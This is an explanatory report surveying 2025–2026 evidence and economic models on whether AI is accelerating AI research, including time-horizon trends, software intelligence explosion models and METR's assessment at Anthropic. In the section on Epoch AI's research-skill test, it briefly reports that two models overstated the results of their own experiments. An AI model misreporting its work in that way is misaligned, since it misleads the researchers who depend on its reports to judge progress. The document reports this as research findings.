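ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve them. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and the public data can't rule one out. It could arise, for instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.

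METR published a broader update in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities AI needs for AI research were growing fast but had become harder to measure. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can score but did worse on tasks that require judgement. They were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, and when METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's trend.

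### Did progress speed up after 2024?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test can't distinguish between models that all fail it or all pass it, but an index can include easy tests to compare weak models and hard tests to compare strong ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on the index, METR's time horizons and two other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted the scores of later models. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models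 started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

This is good evidence of acceleration in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of practice answers, but it may not extend to other kinds of work. The fourth measure, which tests machine learning problems and allows only five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Several other curves fitted the data nearly as well, so the analysis cannot show whether growth will keep accelerating or has moved to a faster steady rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, predicts a return to slower growth because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a share cannot keep growing for long.

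The index itself has not obviously accelerated again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of about 15 points a year since GPT-5.

### Claude Mythos Preview

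Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of the capabilities index, the new model represented about six months of progress, which put it about four months ahead of the previous trend. That jump would be tiny by the standards of past technologies, but people worried that it was the start of a faster trend.

Anthropic calculated that its progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure is higher because it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and one model is not enough to establish a trend.

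Todd noted that outsiders had placed the model on trend on the public index, and guessed that Anthropic's version contained more programming tests. A reader corrected him, explaining that both graphs used Anthropic's data and that the outside one had only converted the scores to make them comparable with those of OpenAI's and Google's models. If the conversion is right, Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but not of the field, which suggests that the company was catching up.

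A larger training run could also explain the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd inferred that it was about five times as large. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as the Google DeepMind researchers estimated, four extra months of progress require only about 2.2 times as much effective compute, so a model five times as large could easily account for the jump. Anthropic would then have made later progress early, and it could not repeat the increase every two months. The cheaper Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, returned to the company's old trend, which also supports this explanation.

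Todd considered two more dramatic possibilities. The first was that AI had learned general skills of planning and correcting its own mistakes, so that a model able to do tasks lasting weeks could soon do tasks lasting months. A reader objected that doing such tasks well does not automatically make a junior programmer able to direct a project lasting years. The second was that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to produce the jump. Todd thought the help was too small for that, and Anthropic credited the advance to human researchers.

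Catching up and a larger model together explain the jump best. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 164 on the public index, about 3 points above the converted score for Mythos Preview. The usual pace would have added about 6. But the converted score is an estimate, and METR later concluded from internal data that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

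### From 5 to 98 percent in fourteen months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. It has about fifty research-level problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

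Steady progress can produce a rise like this. A score of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19 on a typical problem, and 97.6 percent means odds of about 41 to 1. The odds improved about 770-fold in 14 months, doubling about every six weeks. The table shows what the scores would have been if the odds had doubled at that rate throughout. Only the scores for July 2025 and September 2026 are real.

| Date | Score if the odds rise steadily |
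|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0.007% |
| December 2024 | 0.2% |
| July 2025 | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% |

The test has fifty problems, so the lowest possible score above zero is 2 percent. Someone watching only this test would have seen no progress in 2024, a few lucky successes in 2025 and near-perfect scores in 2026. Over almost the same period as the real rise on this test, the top score on the Epoch index rose from 150 to 166, slightly more slowly than before.

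Models may still be at the bottom of such a curve on other tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Models can improve steadily for years without reaching such a standard, so the failures alone give little idea of how far the models still have to go.

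## Models of AI research that automates itself, 2025–2026

People did most of the research behind AI progress in the 2010s and early 2020s. In 2025 and 2026, several economists and AI researchers modelled what would happen if AI took over that research while computing hardware stayed fixed. Better AI would supply more and faster researchers, but each improvement would use up some of the easiest ideas. A software intelligence explosion follows if the supply of researchers grows quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

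### The research equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the terms mean the following:

- *A* is the quality of AI software, usually its efficiency. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, *A* has doubled.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
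- *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* describes how well extra researchers add up. At *λ* = 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. At *λ* = 0.6 they make it only about 52 percent faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate that a fixed staff can achieve by 29 percent.

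With a fixed staff, then, growth keeps slowing down. Once AI does all the research, the staff is no longer fixed. The amount of labour is the compute available for running AI researchers, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when p > 1, which means λ > β, or r = λ/β > 1.

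This ratio, the returns to research effort, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, so people can estimate it from history. Thorstad cited an 18-fold rise in chip researchers, which is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, which gives chips an *r* of about 5.

Papers on the subject use the letter *r* for different things. In Ord's paper it stands for the exponent *p*, while most of the others use it for λ/β. The two are related by p = 1 + β(r − 1), so they pass 1 together but usually differ everywhere else. The table uses the second meaning. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

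| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% longer | 75 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | The same | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 93% as long | 34 months |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 81% as long | 21 months |

Only the cases in the last two rows lead to infinity, but over the first few doublings, growth with an *r* of 1.2 looks much like growth with an *r* of 0.8.

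The table probably starts too slowly, because it assumes that progress is still at today's pace when AI researchers take over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a full working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. At *λ* = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour would immediately make progress 63 times as fast, before any feedback, unless something other than labour held it back.

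However, twenty million copies of a mediocre researcher might not be worth as much as one excellent researcher. Ord points out that a model in which *A* means efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out any gain in intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making their successors cleverer as well as cheaper.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that fully automating AI R&D could well cause such an explosion. They compared how quickly software had become more efficient in several areas of AI with how quickly research inputs had grown. Tadepalli compared published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and gave Eth and Davidson's range for *r* as 1 to 4.

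Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at the data more closely for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), using the number of papers published each year as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90 percent range is entirely above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). It is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

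Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from research on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind these models. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

A more serious problem is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some inventions, such as the transformer, help much more at large scale, so part of the apparent improvement in software may have come from bigger computers. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, leaving about 2.6-fold for everything else. A software explosion would have to proceed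 without growing compute, so its *r* could be well below the historical figure.

Other errors lower the estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. The estimates are better evidence that an explosion is possible than that *r* is above 1.

Chan and colleagues used the averages of Ho and Whitfill's figures, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

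But a *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hoped that the ratio of *λ* to *β* was more reliable than either number alone, but the speed depends on the difference between them. If *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when *λ* is 1 and about three years when *λ* is 0.6.

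In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the size of such an explosion as well as its speed. They guessed that it had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which came from improvements in both software and hardware.

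### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and millions of new researchers would have to share the same machines. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that allows for this, using OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Compute made up about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. They estimated *r* at about 0.96.

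That number still assumes that compute and labour grow together. If compute stays fixed, doubling labour raises research output by only 26 percent, because labour has a third of the weight, and *r* falls to a third of its former value. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6. With compute fixed, none of their estimates allows an explosion.

Other assumptions make compute a harder limit or a softer one. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that has a parameter, *ρ*, for how easily one replaces the other. If labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, research output is

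F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *K* is compute for experiments. When *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and output can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ) times its starting level.

| ρ | Highest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024-fold |
| −0.2 | 32-fold |
| −0.5 | 4-fold |
| −1 | 2-fold |

The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a *ρ* of −0.2, which limits the speed-up in progress to about 30 times, however many AI researchers there are and however capable they are. A tenfold speed-up is still possible under this limit, but it would take about 800 times as much labour.

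A reader objected that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has already varied by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. The post's author found this persuasive and concluded that *ρ* should be closer to zero in the simple version of the formula. The objection is weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, rather than compute in general.

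Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that whether labour can replace compute depends on how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are good enough, labour can replace compute fairly easily in their data. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, labour can hardly replace compute at all, and a software explosion is impossible. More efficient software would not change this, because a laboratory with fixed hardware could still run only the same number of experiments near the maximum size.

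Researchers have successfully used scaling laws to predict from small models how well a known method will work at a larger size, but the laws are less help in choosing among untested methods. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group invents. That would be much better evidence than another analysis of past growth rates.

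Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues write that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. Much of AI research may work the same way, since an AI can make a change and measure whether it helped. Biology is harder because experiments are slow and expensive.

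### Tasks that only people can do

The equation L = CA assumes that AI can do every part of the research. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, built a model in which AI can never do quite all of it. He objected to treating researchers as interchangeable units, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

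Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks still left to humans limit how much research can speed up. With 90 percent of tasks automated and unlimited compute, the speed-up is at most tenfold if no task can substitute for another, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If tasks can substitute for one another to the degree Tadepalli considers most likely, the limit is about 370-fold. Only further gains in capability can raise the limit.

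If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. The AI workforce becomes more versatile but no larger, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. For software efficiency, Tadepalli divided its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency was growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

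Capability was harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He estimated it from METR's time horizons in three steps:

1. He used the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do.
2. He took the growth of the horizon since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, and credited 46 percent of that growth to software rather than compute.
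3. He compared the resulting rate of automation with the growth of research staff, allowing for how far one task can substitute for another.

The result was 3.45, far above the threshold. But the method assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, which METR's own results contradict.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range.

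| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten.

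The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It treats AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency, though such judgement could make an explosion more likely. In a model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors (2026), which includes hardware as well as software, fast enough automation could also overcome the limits set by tasks still left to humans, though nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

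### Training runs and Ord's theorem

A large training run can take three months or more, and researchers cannot use the new model until the run ends. The equations above leave out this delay and treat improvement as continuous, as if researchers could use each small gain in ability immediately.

Toby Ord showed in August 2026 how much difference the delay makes, using the equation dA/dt = A², where *A* starts at 1 and time is measured in training runs of three months. If *A* grows continuously, it reaches infinity after exactly one run. If *A* instead rises by A² only at the end of each run, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is a more than three-millionfold gain in fifteen months, but *A* remains finite at every date.

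The time needed for one round of the loop is the generation time. Ord's theorem states that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains in *A* must add up to more than any finite number.

Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy the first condition, since they add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. Each round is still shorter than the last, but the sum grows without limit, so *A* cannot reach infinity at any finite date, however large the gain in each round. If the times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date even with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

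Some loops are short because an AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, and developers can keep improving a model after its main training instead of starting again. Eth and Davidson also considered AI that makes each training run faster than the one before. Ord thinks the short loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed, and that the others could not get shorter than some minimum time. The normal case therefore becomes growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time, which was impossible in the continuous equation dA/dt = kA^p.

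Ord finds it plausible that progress will start out exponential, at the speed of human research, and then accelerate as AI takes over the research and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

This makes an infinite curve much less believable, but Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. The theorem also gives less reason to rely on *r*, because an *r* measured over a few years cannot show whether growth will keep accelerating. Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times.

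### What AI researchers expect

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion and that it fits the evidence so far. In their view, AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to start one, but newer systems were probably getting close. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think people should take the possibility of full automation in that time seriously.

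They are less sure about the obstacles. They consider the evidence on diminishing returns favourable to an explosion but limited, and the evidence on compute mixed. They found only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence about how much long training runs would slow progress. The companies hold much of the missing information, such as how they divide their compute between running AI researchers and testing ideas.

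That so many prominent people agree is good evidence that the possibility is no longer a fringe concern. It is weaker evidence about *r*, because the paper relies on the same few estimates as everyone else, and Eth and Davidson helped write it.

In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked a much broader group of AI researchers about a similar argument, that once machines do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. More than half of those who answered gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. They were judging technology as a whole, which needs factories and laboratories as well as software, and they answered before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies.

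## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research, 2025–2026

In 2025, researchers began to measure carefully how much AI was already helping with AI research. Equations can't show this, only what would follow if AI took over the research. The first measurements were of programmers, whose productivity METR considers an important input to the pace of AI research.

### A trial with experienced programmers

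Earlier experiments had found that programmers with AI tools worked faster on artificial exercises and, in real jobs, produced 14 to 51 percent more lines of code or separate changes. But AI can raise both counts just by writing wordier code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by defining the tasks before anyone knew who would have AI.

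The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, with over a million lines of code on average, and had contributed to them for about five years. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

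| Estimate | Change in time taken with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On a task that would have taken two hours without AI, the developers thought they had saved 24 minutes when they had lost about 23. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a range of 2 to 39 percent, and Becker and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other programmers or later tools. The developers' mistaken belief matters more for what came later, because companies often rely on their own staff's estimates of how much AI helps.

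METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore out of date, but these experiments don't show how large the speed-up had become.

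### Counting code and tasks at Anthropic

AI companies have far more data on their own researchers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the resulting code ran about three times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

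Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what an eightfold increase in code implies for researchers' productivity. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa 2026), though some of his colleagues disagree.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each finding needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as many findings, and so only twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that either researchers can use extra code in place of other work, for example by trying twenty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best, or much of the extra code has little value. One commenter on Kwa's note described something in between, where their team could test more product ideas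 than before but found good ones about as often.

Anthropic has also reported that the share of AI work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This share does not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If people had needed 26 percent of their working hours for those tasks, and AI now did them instantly, the same staff would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the project still had to wait for something else, such as a training run. It would also be smaller if AI was doing tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value AI added instead of the time it saved, giving the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. But AI can also speed up the remaining 74 percent of the work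 under closer supervision, so the true speed-up could be well above 1.35.

Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models of February 2026 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and thought it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although research could speed up a great deal before that.

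### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic later gave METR much better access. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

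METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

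Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the old pace. Overall, METR judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make comparing their scores misleading. METR could not determine which explanation was right.

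*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that progress might slow again if extra compute caused the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw the company's compute data and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

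METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR called this judgement very uncertain and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the attribution or recalculate the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, an outside evaluator's reading of secret data is better evidence than the company's word.

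Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

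The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

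### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
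2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, making discoveries twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the researchers may need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

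The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour in the second step. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's records that labour has only a third of the weight. The table compares the two weightings, using the Google DeepMind researchers' estimates that training compute grows 3.75-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year. It leaves out the third step.

| Speed of researchers with AI | Overall pace if labour has half the weight | Overall pace if labour has a third |
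|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 33 times | 3.2 times | 2.0 times |

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. This is weak support, since the programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. In April 2026 people at Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold gain was very unlikely, because everyone would have to do everything four times as fast, including thinking and going to meetings.

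A tenfold speed-up is even stranger. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it however many people it hired. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to prefer METR's lower figure, because a pace of 1.4 would require researchers to work only about 3.5 times as fast, if labour has half the weight.

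### Google DeepMind and the tests of research skill

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

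A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a quite different account. In an interview on 29 November, reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI was helping to design and debug new models, tune their settings and generate training data, although Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process ran by itself.

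The October report and the November interview could both be right. AI can help a company finish and release models sooner without increasing how much they improve each year, and it may also have become more helpful since October. But the report is better evidence because it is based on a measured trend, while the published remarks from the interview include no figure for the speed-up.

Direct tests of research skill also gave poor results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the problem. In *Can AI agents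 conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but researchers from the original projects rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because people there still choose the ideas and judge the results. The tests are evidence against the view that AI could soon run the whole research process alone. But the two models in the main test were not the strongest available by October, and Epoch AI cannot use the same method to test models whose training data describes it.

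### Naam's question and the unreleased models

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion. He had also questioned the size of the Mythos Preview jump, using a Claude model to convert its score to Epoch AI's public scale. His question is reasonable because the top score on that scale had been rising slightly more slowly than before, while companies were already using AI for much of their programming.

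METR's report two months later made a reply possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change, but thinks this reading fails once the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also pointed out that companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with far more compute.

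The unreleased models affect the estimate less than this exchange suggests. An earlier estimate in the documentation for one of Anthropic's models was already about 1.7 times the old pace, and the new data raised it to 1.9. Leaving out other companies' models has a much larger effect, raising the estimate from 1.4 to 1.9. Naam could accept everything METR found at Anthropic and still point out that the field as a whole had hardly sped up.

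### The schedule in "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, an almost month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI makes the company's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without it in early 2026, 3 times as fast in January 2027, and 4 times as fast in March.

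These numbers cover algorithms alone, so METR's 1.9 is not directly comparable. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, and algorithms normally account for a little under half of all progress, then AI made Anthropic's algorithms improve about 2.6 times as fast. Since that is an average over the year to October 2026, Anthropic would be ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz puts the lead at several months. Starting from 1.4 instead of 1.9 gives about 1.7, which is close to the scenario's schedule. Judging by its October report, Google DeepMind would be well behind that schedule.

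Even the lower figure is remarkable, given that many people found the scenario far-fetched. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. However, by December 2026 only the least dramatic part of the scenario had been tested. The most important months, in which AI replaces the researchers and then far surpasses them, were still to come.

### Why a doubled pace fits both kinds of takeoff

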